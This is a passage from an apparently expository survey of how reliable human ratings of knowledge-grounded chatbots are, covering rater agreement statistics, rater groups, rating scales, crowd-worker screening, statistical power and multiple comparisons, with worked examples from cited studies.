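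How much this matters depends on how often citations are wrong, and estimates vary widely. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined more than 760,000 citations from ten models and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) used a different measure and found rates of 1.6% to 6.4%. The rate was highest when models answered from search-result snippets without opening any page. Errors were also concentrated in outdated answers. On one set of questions, 27 of the 33 relevant citations in outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 in up-to-date answers. Users who don't open the links would probably rate both kinds of answer about the same.

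## Experiments on how far raters agree

Raters can easily agree that a chatbot's answers look reliable without ever opening its links. To interpret an agreement figure, a reader needs to know what the raters had to decide, what they could see, who they were and how much the replies varied. Each of these can change the figure, sometimes by more than the difference between good and bad ratings does.

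### Agreement on each criterion

For every criterion in the Topical-Chat rubric, Mehri and Eskenazi calculated the correlation between each pair of raters and took the average. They did the same for PersonaChat, where the supplied text describes a character. These are Spearman correlations:

| Criterion | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Natural | 0.49 | 0.48 |
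| Maintains context | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses knowledge | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Of the five specific criteria, raters agreed most about knowledge use in both datasets. On Topical-Chat, they agreed least about naturalness, where one rater's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. The raters were dialogue researchers who had discussed a trial round, so the figures don't measure how closely crowd workers would agree if given the same instructions.

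The choice of replies also raised agreement. Two of the six replies to each Topical-Chat conversation came from people and were much better than the chatbot's. If two raters knew only which of the six sources a reply came from, and randomly said yes as often as the real raters did for that source, their answers would still correlate at about 0.20 for both understandability and knowledge use. Most of the 0.71 correlation for knowledge use must therefore reflect agreement about individual replies, but raters comparing several equally good chatbots would probably agree less.

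*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) criticises how Mehri and Eskenazi report agreement. An average of correlations is hard to interpret because correlations can't be added like ordinary numbers. Mehri and Eskenazi also report that all their correlations are significant at the 0.01 level, but this only rules out a correlation of zero, a very low bar for raters who are supposed to be measuring the same thing.

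Raters agreed somewhat more on attribution. In a study by Rashkin and colleagues, trained annotators applied AIS to Wizard of Wikipedia replies with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, just below the usual standard of 0.80. This is roughly comparable with the correlation of 0.71 for knowledge use, because a correlation and an alpha are about equal on a yes/no question if the raters say yes equally often.

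The alpha of 0.7 that Dziri and colleagues report for BEGIN may be lower because their annotators had a third label, "generic", and often had longer sources to check. Source length seemed to matter in the AIS study, where alpha for attribution fell to 0.69 when the source was a whole news article. Experienced annotators took over four minutes to judge each summary, compared with 73 seconds for a conversational reply.

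### Narrow and broad questions

Raters can check whether a reply uses a fact by looking for the fact in the reply. They judge whether the reply is natural by comparing it with their own idea of how people talk, which may differ from one rater to the next. Narrow questions leave less room for such differences. Attribution is harder to judge than knowledge use, but AIS gives raters a sentence to test and rules for many awkward cases.

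Raters agreed poorly about understandability, even though it was also a yes/no question. Mehri and Eskenazi point out that most PersonaChat replies were simple and the few confusing ones depended on background knowledge. For example, a rater who knows that "cod" can stand for the video game Call of Duty will understand a reply that puzzles someone else.

Overall quality is the broadest question in the rubric, yet raters on Topical-Chat agreed on it as much as they did on knowledge use. On PersonaChat, they agreed on it less than on knowledge use but more than on any other criterion. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that an overall impression smooths out ambiguities in the separate criteria. Raters also based this score on their other five answers, which probably helped because combining several judgments cancels out some of the random differences between two raters.

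FaithDial defined engagingness narrowly, as whether a reply encouraged the other person to respond, and its raters reached an alpha of at least 0.75 on every criterion.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared ratings with a method that asks only about specific behaviour. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. Annotators marked, for example, each message in which a chatbot contradicted something it had said earlier, instead of scoring its consistency from 1 to 5. The method used 16 such yes/no labels, including one for using factual knowledge accurately and one for getting it wrong. Annotators from the same company also scored the conversations on eight general qualities and chose between pairs of conversations.

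A second annotator repeated the work on 100 of the conversations. Agreement, measured by alpha, was higher for most of the behaviour labels than for most of the scores and choices. Both the wording of the questions and the annotators' training may have contributed to this difference. Annotators had to pass a practice test before they could label behaviour, and the test showed them where and why their answers differed from the researchers'.

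Annotators may also agree more when they answer fewer questions at once. In the first trial of the behaviour labels, annotators worked on four to nine labels at a time and complained that there was too much to keep track of. Alpha was 0.18. In the next trial, they worked on one to four related labels at a time, and alpha rose to 0.49. More of the annotators in this trial had a graduate-level education, but alpha also rose among those annotators alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. Each trial included only a few conversations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

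Annotators took about 15 minutes to label the behaviour in one conversation with the final set of labels, but under three minutes to score the conversation as a whole. The factual labels were among the slowest to collect. They measure whether a response is accurate, not whether a source supports it, because annotators were given no text to check it against.

### Trained raters and experts

Annotators who train together may agree because they have learned the same habits. To look into this, Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators' AIS ratings with those of two experts, who both co-wrote the paper. The experts rated 50 replies from QReCC, the dataset of conversational questions, and 50 news summaries. They worked separately, then discussed their answers and agreed on a joint one, and they could mark a case as acceptable either way. They did not rate any Wizard of Wikipedia replies,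 so the alpha of 0.79 for that dataset was not checked against expert ratings.

The table gives the percentage of matching answers, with alpha in brackets.

| What they judged | Annotators with one another | Annotators with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational replies: interpretable | 96% (0.91) | 81% (0.54) |
| Conversational replies: attributable | 89% (0.76) | 78% (0.54) |
| News summaries: interpretable | 80% (0.46) | 60% (−0.04) |
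| News summaries: attributable | 89% (0.69) | 86% (0.61) |

The annotators agreed more with one another than with the experts on all four questions, and were more lenient than the experts were. In one example, a user asks about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the chatbot names a fund that he created in 2002. In the source, the fund's creator appears as "mayer", and his full name appears only later, in a reference to "john mayer items" for auction. Annotators accepted the reply, but the experts rejected it, apparently because the difference in names left some doubt that the source was about the same person.

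The experts' answer isn't obviously better. The formal definition of AIS depends on what an ordinary listener would accept, and many ordinary listeners would work out who "mayer" is from the mention of John Mayer items. Rashkin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguity in the source or the reply. For interpretability of summaries, though, alpha was about zero, which means that the annotators agreed with the experts no more than they would have by chance. The summaries came from the terse highlights that news sites print above their articles, and the two groups evidently had different ideas of how vague such a text can be and still be interpretable.

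Leniency affects percentages more than rankings. If annotators accept a few doubtful replies from every chatbot, all the attribution scores will be too high, but the best chatbot may still come first. Ji and colleagues describe a similar case from the first Alexa Prize, a competition for chatbots on Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon employees gave scores 20% lower on average than ordinary users did, but the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93.

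In a separate, more favourable audit of the AIS ratings, a project leader from the annotation team checked about 4% of the conversational ratings and approved 99% of them. The leader supervised these annotators and presumably interpreted the rules as they did, so the audit is better evidence that the annotators followed their training than that an outsider would agree with their ratings.

### Developers, students and paid annotators

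In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) reused the 400 conversations from their earlier study to test how much ratings depend on who gives them. They compared four groups of raters. The first was the 46 students who had talked with the chatbots. The other three groups read the transcripts: eight students from the same university, 32 paid annotators from the company SurgeHQ, and three chatbot developers who had not worked on the chatbots being tested.

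The table shows alpha for scores from 1 to 5. The last column compares the students who had the conversations with the paid annotators who read them.

| Criterion | Developers | Students who read | Paid annotators | Students who chatted, with paid annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Engagingness | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Informativeness | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
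| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Every figure is below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. On most criteria, the developers agreed with one another more than the other raters did, but only 25 conversations had scores from two developers. When the developers instead compared conversations in pairs, their alpha for overall quality was a perfect 1.00, but it was based on only 11 pairs.

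The students who had the conversations and the annotators who read them agreed only slightly about informativeness, perhaps because the annotators had to guess whether a message had told the student anything new. Alpha between the two groups was also only 0.24 for engagingness, so reading a transcript seems a poor way to judge how much a particular person enjoyed a conversation.

Researchers usually care more about how chatbots compare than about each conversation. Finch and colleagues therefore expressed the gap between each pair of chatbots as an effect size, which for scores is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. When groups other than the developers scored conversations, their effect sizes for the same pair of chatbots rarely differed by more than 0.2. The effect sizes differed more when the groups chose between conversations.

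The developers often differed from the other groups by more than 0.4, mainly because they saw larger gaps between the chatbots. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict what ordinary people would think. The Topical-Chat raters were also specialists and may have found some chatbot settings much worse than the public would have. However, the comparison included only three developers, so their personal tastes could explain much of the difference.

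### Scales and reference points

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, kept the replies the same and varied the scale. They took 50 conversations from Reddit and had three chatbots reply to each. Four groups of 40 Mechanical Turk workers judged the replies for readability and coherence, each in a different way:

- The first group used a six-point scale.
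- The second saw a human reply with a score of 100 and scored each chatbot's reply relative to it, from 0 to 999. This method is known as magnitude estimation.
- The third did the same, but a formula set the human reply's score separately for each conversation.
- The fourth ranked the replies from best to worst.

The researchers measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between replies with the variation between raters.

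| Method | Readability | Coherence | Correlation between readability and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Relative to a calculated score | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The figures look excellent next to those for Topical-Chat, but they almost certainly describe the average of all 40 workers and not a single worker. When Santhanam and Shaikh split a group in two, by how long the workers took, both parts usually had lower figures than the whole group. This is what happens with averages, because an average of more people is more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of k raters if a single rater's reliability is r:

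R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 40 raters, an R of 0.95 corresponds to an r of about 0.32, and an R of 0.75 to an r of 0.07. Even with the best of the four methods, one worker's readability scores therefore predicted another's poorly. Averages of 40 workers are dependable, but few studies can afford to have 40 people score each reply.

Santhanam and Shaikh recommend magnitude estimation for its consistency, but it may make readability and coherence harder to tell apart. Scores for the two criteria were nearly unrelated on the six-point scale but strongly correlated when workers scored replies relative to a human one. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first number one sees. Workers may have compared each reply with the human one only once and entered much the same number for both criteria. If so, the method made workers more consistent partly by making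 them less able to distinguish the criteria, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who wants separate scores.

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) describes its experiment with 77 crowd workers as the first on anchoring in chatbot ratings that its authors knew of.

Workers without experience of similar studies also agreed more than those with it, which Santhanam and Shaikh think may be because experienced workers brought fixed ideas. Unequal group sizes exaggerate this difference. For readability rated relative to 100, agreement was 0.95 among 33 newcomers and 0.37 among seven experienced workers. Using the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate agreement for a single worker gives about 0.37 and 0.08. The gap is still large, but the experienced group was small.

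### Screening crowd workers

Ji and colleagues screened crowd workers carefully to try to get dependable results. Each worker on Mechanical Turk talked with six chatbots and rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each conversation, such as that it was interesting. The rating scale ran from 0 to 100, with labels only at the ends.

The researchers made one of the six chatbots deliberately bad. It replied with random messages from other conversations, with some of the words swapped for unrelated ones. If a worker's scores for this chatbot were not significantly lower than for the others, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings. A more common check is to include a conversation that is known to be good, but a worker who gives everything a high score will pass it.

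In three rounds of about 250 workers each, 69.5%, 56.0% and 69.0% of workers passed a test of whether they could separate real conversation from nonsense. Scores from pairs of workers who failed were nearly unrelated, while the most common correlation among pairs who passed was between 0.6 and 0.7. Workers who failed spent slightly longer on each conversation, on average, than those who passed, so a minimum time limit would not have caught them.

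The researchers then adjusted for harsh and lenient workers by converting each score into its distance from that worker's average, measured in standard deviations. They averaged the results for each of ten chatbots and repeated the experiment. The chatbots' overall scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.969. The correlation was at least 0.90 for most of the seven statements, but only 0.65 for whether the chatbot seemed robotic. A third round, in which the researchers set the topic instead of letting workers choose, also gave very similar overall scores.

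The correlation of 0.969 between the two rounds is based on averages of at least 100 conversations per chatbot in the first round, and the chatbots differed a lot in quality. However, when Ji and colleagues tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 0.05 level, the two rounds led to the same conclusion for 82% of the 45 pairs. The experiment also combined a new scale, screening and an adjustment for harshness, so comparing the rounds doesn't isolate the effect of each.

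While preparing their behaviour labels, Finch and colleagues gave students, Mechanical Turk workers and SurgeHQ annotators the same five conversations and two weeks to label them. Only the SurgeHQ annotators finished, because too few students took part and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the practice tests. The SurgeHQ annotators had been picked for good work on earlier projects and earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others, so pay and selection may explain the difference as much as the platform does.

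Neither kind of check was designed for knowledge-grounded replies. A worker who easily notices that random messages make no sense can still miss that a fluent reply misstates a date from the source. To screen raters for how well they judge attribution, researchers would need to plant small errors in some replies.

The checks also date from before language models became good raters. A worker who had a chatbot fill in the scores would probably pass the test by Ji and colleagues, because any current model can distinguish a sensible conversation from random messages. Two such workers might agree very closely, but this would only show that they had used similar models.

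### When nearly every reply gets the same score

Suppose two raters check 100 replies for unsupported statements. Each flags five replies, but they have only two of these in common, so they disagree about six replies and agree about the other 94. Because each rater passes 95% of the replies, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and Cohen's kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. If each rater had flagged half the replies, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

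The lower figure reflects real disagreement, though some researchers treat it as a quirk of the formula. When one rater flags a reply, the other confirms it only two times out of five. That should worry anyone who wants to know which replies contain unsupported statements, and it is easy to miss in the 94% figure. For estimating only how common such statements are, it is more reassuring that each rater flagged 5% of replies, though both could have missed the same errors.

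Kappa is also unstable when flags are rare. It would have been 0.58 if the raters had agreed on three flagged replies instead of two, and 0.16 if they had agreed on one. Finch and colleagues had this problem with their labels for insulting and uninterpretable messages. The chatbots produced so few of either that the margins of error for alpha were very wide.

The AIS ratings for Wizard of Wikipedia contain a clear example of the effect. Annotators gave matching answers 93% of the time on whether a reply was interpretable and 88% of the time on whether it was attributable, yet alpha was only 0.60 for the first question and 0.79 for the second. Nearly all the replies were interpretable, while attributable and unattributable replies were both common. (With 88% agreement on a yes/no question, alpha can normally be no higher than about 0.76, so the two published figures for attribution probably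 cover slightly different sets of ratings.)

Raw agreement and kappa are most informative together. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the agreement between their two human annotators as consistently high in *ragR*, a paper on software for building and testing systems that answer from documents. That description could cover quite different results for judgments such as whether a statement has support. If two annotators agree on 95% of statements, kappa is 0.90 when half the statements are unsupported, but only about 0.6 when about 7% are.

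*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from a test of a system that answers questions using the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators scored 100 answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Faithfulness to the retrieved articles averaged 4.78, but agreement on it, measured by alpha, was 0.01. Alpha was 0.50 for whether the answer addressed the question and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved articles, and scores on both criteria averaged about 4.2.

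Hussain and Nielbo argue that the alpha of 0.01 results from the high scores rather than real disagreement. They say even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if almost every answer received the same score.

Annotators who agree perfectly have an alpha of 1, as long as their scores vary at all. If every score is identical, alpha is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

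Suppose two annotators each rate 100 answers, giving 22 of them a 4 and the rest a 5, for an average of 4.78. If they give 4s to the same 22 answers, alpha is 1. If they each pick the 22 at random, they both give a 4 to about five answers, their scores match on about 66 of the 100, and alpha is about 0. The average is the same either way, so a high average can't explain a low alpha by itself.

An alpha of 0.01 means that Hussain and Nielbo's annotators hardly agreed on which answers were not well supported. The annotators may still have been correct that most answers were, and Hussain and Nielbo are right that a few careless scores can sharply lower alpha when the scores fall in a narrow range. But with so little agreement, the scores are weak evidence about whether any particular answer is faithful, and they can't show that one version of the system is more faithful than another. Annotators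 who mostly gave 5s without checking could have produced a similar average.

The paper has one better argument, which is that the annotators' average faithfulness scores correlated at 0.59 with those of an automatic judge, and pure noise would not produce that. But this correlation is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.01, which would give the average of three annotators a reliability of only about 0.03. A measure that unreliable should not correlate with anything else at much more than 0.17. One annotator may have been much stricter than the others, which lowers alpha but not necessarily the correlation, or one may have done most of the careful checking. The annotators' individual scores would help explain the discrepancy.

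If a system rarely makes unsupported statements, 100 random answers will contain too few of them to show whether annotators can recognise one. Researchers can add answers that are more likely to be unfaithful, as Chen and colleagues did for TRIVIA+, and report how often a second annotator confirms the first annotator's flags. They would still need a random sample to estimate how often the system is unfaithful.

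## What a small rated sample can show about which system is better

Raters see only a sample of the replies a chatbot could write, so even if they agree perfectly, a different sample would give a different average. Many studies rate 100 or fewer replies per system. At that size, luck in the choice of conversations can easily outweigh a real difference between two systems.

### A gap of three replies

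Mehri and Eskenazi's chatbot averaged 0.47 for knowledge use on Topical-Chat when it always picked the most likely next word, and 0.42 when it picked at random from a narrow range of likely words. Each average covers replies to 60 contexts, so the gap amounts to three replies.

Suppose for now that each reply has one yes/no label and that the two sets of replies are unrelated samples. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling luck, is then:

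SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n} = √[(0.47 × 0.53 + 0.42 × 0.58) / 60] ≈ 0.09

The gap of 0.05 is just over half a standard error. If the two methods were equally good, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 58% of the time. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from −0.13 to 0.23. Always picking the most likely word could therefore be much better for knowledge use, or somewhat worse.

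Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of replies they need from each system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 0.47 and 0.42, n is about 1,550, or 26 times as many replies as the study had. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many replies. The table shows the gaps that different sample sizes can detect when the rates are a little below 50%.

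| Replies per system | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 60 | 25 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 500 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 1,550 | 5 points |

Sixty contexts are enough to detect the biggest differences in the study. Newly written human replies averaged 0.96 for knowledge use, 0.49 above the chatbot's best setting, and sampling chance can't explain a gap that large.

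The figure of 1,550 applies only if the true gap is five points, and the study can't establish that. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* against calculating a finished study's power from the gap it observed. They recommend calculating power before the study, for a range of plausible gaps.

Small studies also distort the differences they detect. If the true gap is five points, only about 9% of studies with 60 replies per system will find a significant difference. To be significant, the gap in the sample has to be at least 18 points, more than three times the real one. About one in 14 of these significant results would favour the worse system. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see large differences that later studies can't reproduce.

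### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Rashkin and colleagues started with 200 replies from each system in their attribution study. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the T5 model with controls for faithfulness scored 92.4%, and the next best system, Dodeca, scored 60.1%. About 184 replies from each remained after the raters set aside the unusable and uninterpretable ones. The gap of 32 points has a standard error of about four points and a 95% interval from 24 to 40, so there is little doubt that the T5 model was more faithful on this kind of conversation.

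On QReCC, the dataset of conversational questions, a small T5 scored 87.9% and a larger one 87.2%. Both were trained on the task and given the source. The 0.7-point gap amounts to one or two replies and isn't significant, but this doesn't show that the models are equally faithful. The interval for the difference runs from seven points in favour of the small model to six in favour of the larger one, and a difference at either end could matter to someone choosing between them.

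Researchers who want to show that two systems are about equally good have to state the largest difference they would ignore, then collect enough replies to rule out anything larger. If the two T5 models were equal, researchers would need about 750 replies from each for an 80% chance of showing that they were within five points of each other. Detecting a true difference of 0.7 points would take about 35,000 replies from each.

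Attribution percentages can also be based on far fewer replies than the stated sample. Most replies from the small T5 model not trained on QReCC were uninterpretable, so its score of 82.6% covers only about 86 replies and has a margin of error of eight points either way. Those replies may also come from easier conversations than the uninterpretable ones.

### Replies to the same conversation

Mehri and Eskenazi's chatbot replied to the same 60 contexts in every setting. Some facts are easy to work into a reply and others are nearly impossible, so two settings will often succeed or fail on the same contexts. Comparing the settings within each context removes this shared variation in difficulty, but the calculation for unrelated samples does not.

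For yes/no labels, the usual method is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of contexts in which only the first system's reply uses the fact, and c the number in which only the second system's does:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Contexts in which both replies use the fact, or neither does, drop out of the calculation. The more often the systems have the same result, the fewer contexts a study needs to detect a gap of five points:

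| Contexts with the same result for both systems | Contexts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% (about what chance gives here) | 1,550 |
| 70% | 940 |
| 90% | 310 |

The published averages don't show how often the two settings had the same result. This may have happened often, since the same model wrote both sets of replies. Mehri and Eskenazi released the individual ratings, so other researchers can count the matches.

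But with one label per reply, a gap of three replies can't be statistically significant. The evidence would be strongest if the settings differed in only three contexts and the likeliest-word setting won all three. Even then, if each of those contexts were a coin toss, one setting or the other would win all three a quarter of the time.

### Three ratings of one reply

Three raters scored each reply, so each average covers 180 ratings. Treating these as 180 separate replies would cut the standard error from 0.09 to 0.05, which is too low. A second rating of the same reply mostly repeats the first and gives no information about how the chatbot would do in another conversation.

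If N replies have K ratings each, and r is the correlation between two raters, then all the ratings together are worth about this many replies with one rating each:

NK / [1 + (K − 1)r]

Raters' scores for knowledge use correlated at 0.71, so the 180 ratings of 60 replies are equivalent to about 74 independent ratings (180 / 2.42), and the standard error is about 0.08. The correlation was probably a little lower among replies from a single setting, which would raise the equivalent number of ratings slightly. Even with unlimited raters, the 60 replies would be equivalent to only about 85 independent ratings.

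Ratings from the same live conversation are also correlated. If a rater's answers about eight messages correlate at 0.3, together they give less information than three independent answers. Collecting a single score per conversation avoids this problem, but it left the SeeKeR study with only about 100 scores per chatbot.

Ratings also overlap because the same people rate many replies. Only a handful of people rated the Topical-Chat replies. Harsh raters had little effect on the comparison, because each one scored all the replies to a context. But a rater who particularly disliked one setting's style would have affected the result, and having the same few people rate more contexts would not have corrected this.

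In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of overlap can matter. They simulated comparisons between a model whose labels matched people's and one with some labels changed at random. One of their datasets consists of social media comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation treated each comment's ratings as separate from the rest, it needed 500 ratings to find a significant difference in how often the models matched the majority label. When it kept track of who had rated which batch, it needed 2,500.

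### What typical studies can detect

Card and colleagues looked at 117 comparisons between a new model and the best existing one, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of the comparisons, people had rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three.

To estimate the power of rating studies, Card and colleagues simulated ratings with a known difference between two models, ran the significance test on them and repeated this many times. Power is the share of runs in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. They based the variation between texts and between raters on several large sets of actual ratings.

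With 100 items, three raters per item and the amount of variation found in most of these datasets, a study has adequate power only if the gap between systems is about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with less variation, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes at least ten raters per item. The largest gap between any two of Mehri and Eskenazi's four chatbot settings, on any criterion, is 0.13 when converted to the 0 to 1 scale. They collected their ratings for a different purpose, and the ratings are weak evidence about which setting is best.

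The choice of analysis can reduce a study's statistical power. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a survey in which 68 of 85 papers treated the points on a rating scale as evenly spaced, as if the step from "bad" to "neutral" equalled the step from "good" to "very good". According to other work it cites, this assumption makes real differences harder to detect. In another survey, only 23% of papers reported any significance test.

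### More replies or more raters

A team that can collect 180 ratings per system could have one person rate each of 180 replies, or have several people rate each of a smaller number. The table shows the standard error of the gap, calculated with the earlier formula for a yes/no question with rates of 0.47 and 0.42.

| Replies × raters per reply | Correlation between raters 0.71 | Correlation between raters 0.30 |
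|---|---|---|
| 180 × 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 60 × 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 18 × 10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

When comparing two averages, paying to have more replies rated is better than paying for more ratings of each reply, as long as raters agree more than they would by chance. The advantage is smaller on criteria where they agree less. It also shrinks if reading a new conversation takes much longer than rating another reply to a conversation already read.

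Several recent papers seem to recommend collecting more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures of performance. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, based on datasets about toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell two models apart on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient budget nearly always used more than ten raters per item.

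However, these studies test models that label texts, and the researchers check the models' labels against people's. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a good model should reproduce that split, and one or two ratings can't reveal it. In a chatbot comparison, by contrast, people rate the chatbots' replies, and the researcher usually wants only the average. Even for labelling models, the advice depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

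*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a finding by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones for choosing between two models, but only under particular assumptions.

Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item for ratings of generated text, but their simulations add workers to a fixed number of items, which increases the total number of ratings. Some of the benefit comes from having more raters, which reduces the influence of any one person's tastes. A study can get that part of the benefit with one rating per reply by dividing the replies among many raters.

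For knowledge use and attribution, a team on a fixed budget should usually collect more contexts and have a second person rate some of the replies to measure agreement. Engagingness may need more raters per reply, because an average of 2 out of 3 could mean that everyone found a reply mildly interesting or that half loved it and half were bored. A pilot round can help the team decide how many contexts and raters to use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains how to estimate the variation that comes from items and from raters, and work out how many of each a study needs.

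### Five systems and four

Researchers also use rated samples to test automatic measures. They average the human scores and the automatic scores for each system, then check whether both averages rank the systems in the same order. The sample size for this test is the number of systems, however many replies people have rated.

Mehri and Eskenazi report that USR, their automatic measure, had a Spearman correlation of 1.0 with human ratings of overall quality on both Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. They excluded the reference replies, which left five sources of replies for Topical-Chat and four for PersonaChat, counting the newly written human replies as one source.

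The published figures fit those numbers. Without ties, Spearman's correlation for m systems is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The sum of the squared differences is always even, so the possible values of ρ are 0.1 apart for five systems and 0.2 apart for four. All the Topical-Chat figures are multiples of 0.1, including 0.7 and 0.9, which neither four nor six systems can produce. The PersonaChat figures are all multiples of 0.2 except one, −0.2108, which is possible with four systems if two of them tie.

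The five systems on Topical-Chat can be ordered in 120 ways and the four on PersonaChat in 24, so a measure that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 120 or 1 in 24 chance of a perfect score. The test was easier than these odds imply, because the human replies were far better than the rest. A measure that put the human replies first and ranked the chatbots at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of a perfect score on Topical-Chat and a 1 in 6 chance on PersonaChat.

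The human ranking is uncertain. Two of the chatbot settings on Topical-Chat averaged 2.40 and 2.39 for overall quality, a difference of about two points in total over 180 ratings. If their order had been reversed, USR's correlation would have fallen to 0.9, matching several older measures.

Mehri and Eskenazi write that USR significantly outperformed all the other measures, but on PersonaChat, F-1 also scored 1.0. F-1 counts the words a reply shares with the reference reply, and its correlation with people's scores for individual PersonaChat replies was only about 0.13. On Topical-Chat, a meaningless string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks got a higher F-1 score than a trained chatbot. F-1's perfect score on PersonaChat may be partly luck, since the researchers tested 17 measures. If all 17 had ranked the four systems at random and independently, the chance of at least one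 perfect score would have been about 50%.

The appendix also gives identical system-level correlations for all six PersonaChat criteria. They can't all be right, because raters ranked the chatbots differently on interest than on overall quality.

### Many criteria at once

Testing more criteria raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. If two systems are equally good and a study tests six independent criteria at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). Comparing each pair of Mehri and Eskenazi's four chatbot settings on all six criteria would take 36 tests. If the settings were equally good, about two tests would be significant on average.

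Scores on different criteria tend to move together, so when a system looks better by chance on one criterion, it often looks better on others too. For example, a system that happens to get easy contexts may score higher for coherence, interest and knowledge use. These three results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, although readers may count them separately.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with six criteria a result needs a p-value below about 0.008. Holm's version is less strict: it applies that limit to the smallest p-value, 5% divided by five to the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its limit. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), a study of how many annotators a dataset needs, uses Holm's version. Either correction makes real differences harder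 to detect. At the strictest limit, finding the five-point gap in knowledge use would take about 2,400 replies per system instead of 1,550. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by naming one main criterion before they see any scores.

### Contexts and baselines

These calculations account only for the chance of drawing one set of contexts rather than another from the same pool, not for differences between that pool and the conversations people will have. For Wizard of Wikipedia, Rashkin and colleagues kept only replies to messages with a question mark, so their results are weak evidence of how faithful the systems are when a user makes a remark. Their sample and the Topical-Chat sample both came from the part of the test data whose topics were well covered in training. Rating more replies from the same pool would compare the systems more precisely on familiar topics, but the ranking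 might be different on new topics.

One system may also have been tuned more carefully than the other. Mehri and Eskenazi caution that their results don't show that picking the most likely word is better than choosing words at random, because they hadn't tuned the settings for random choice, such as the temperature, which controls how often less likely words are chosen. If a new system has had weeks of tuning and its rival runs on default settings, a large sample will reliably show the benefit of the tuning, and researchers may mistake it for a benefit of the new design.

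### What to report

Readers often can't check these points. Of the experiments in Card and colleagues' survey, 34% didn't give the number of ratings per item and 28% didn't give the number of workers. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for describing such experiments, asks for the number and kind of evaluators and for a power calculation with the script behind it. A report that ranks knowledge-grounded chatbots should state:

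- the question raters answered, the scale, and whether they could see the supplied knowledge
- how the researchers chose the contexts, and how many replies they dropped and why
- the numbers of contexts, ratings per reply and different raters, and whether the same people rated every system
- whether all the systems replied to the same contexts, and whether the test took account of this and of repeated ratings
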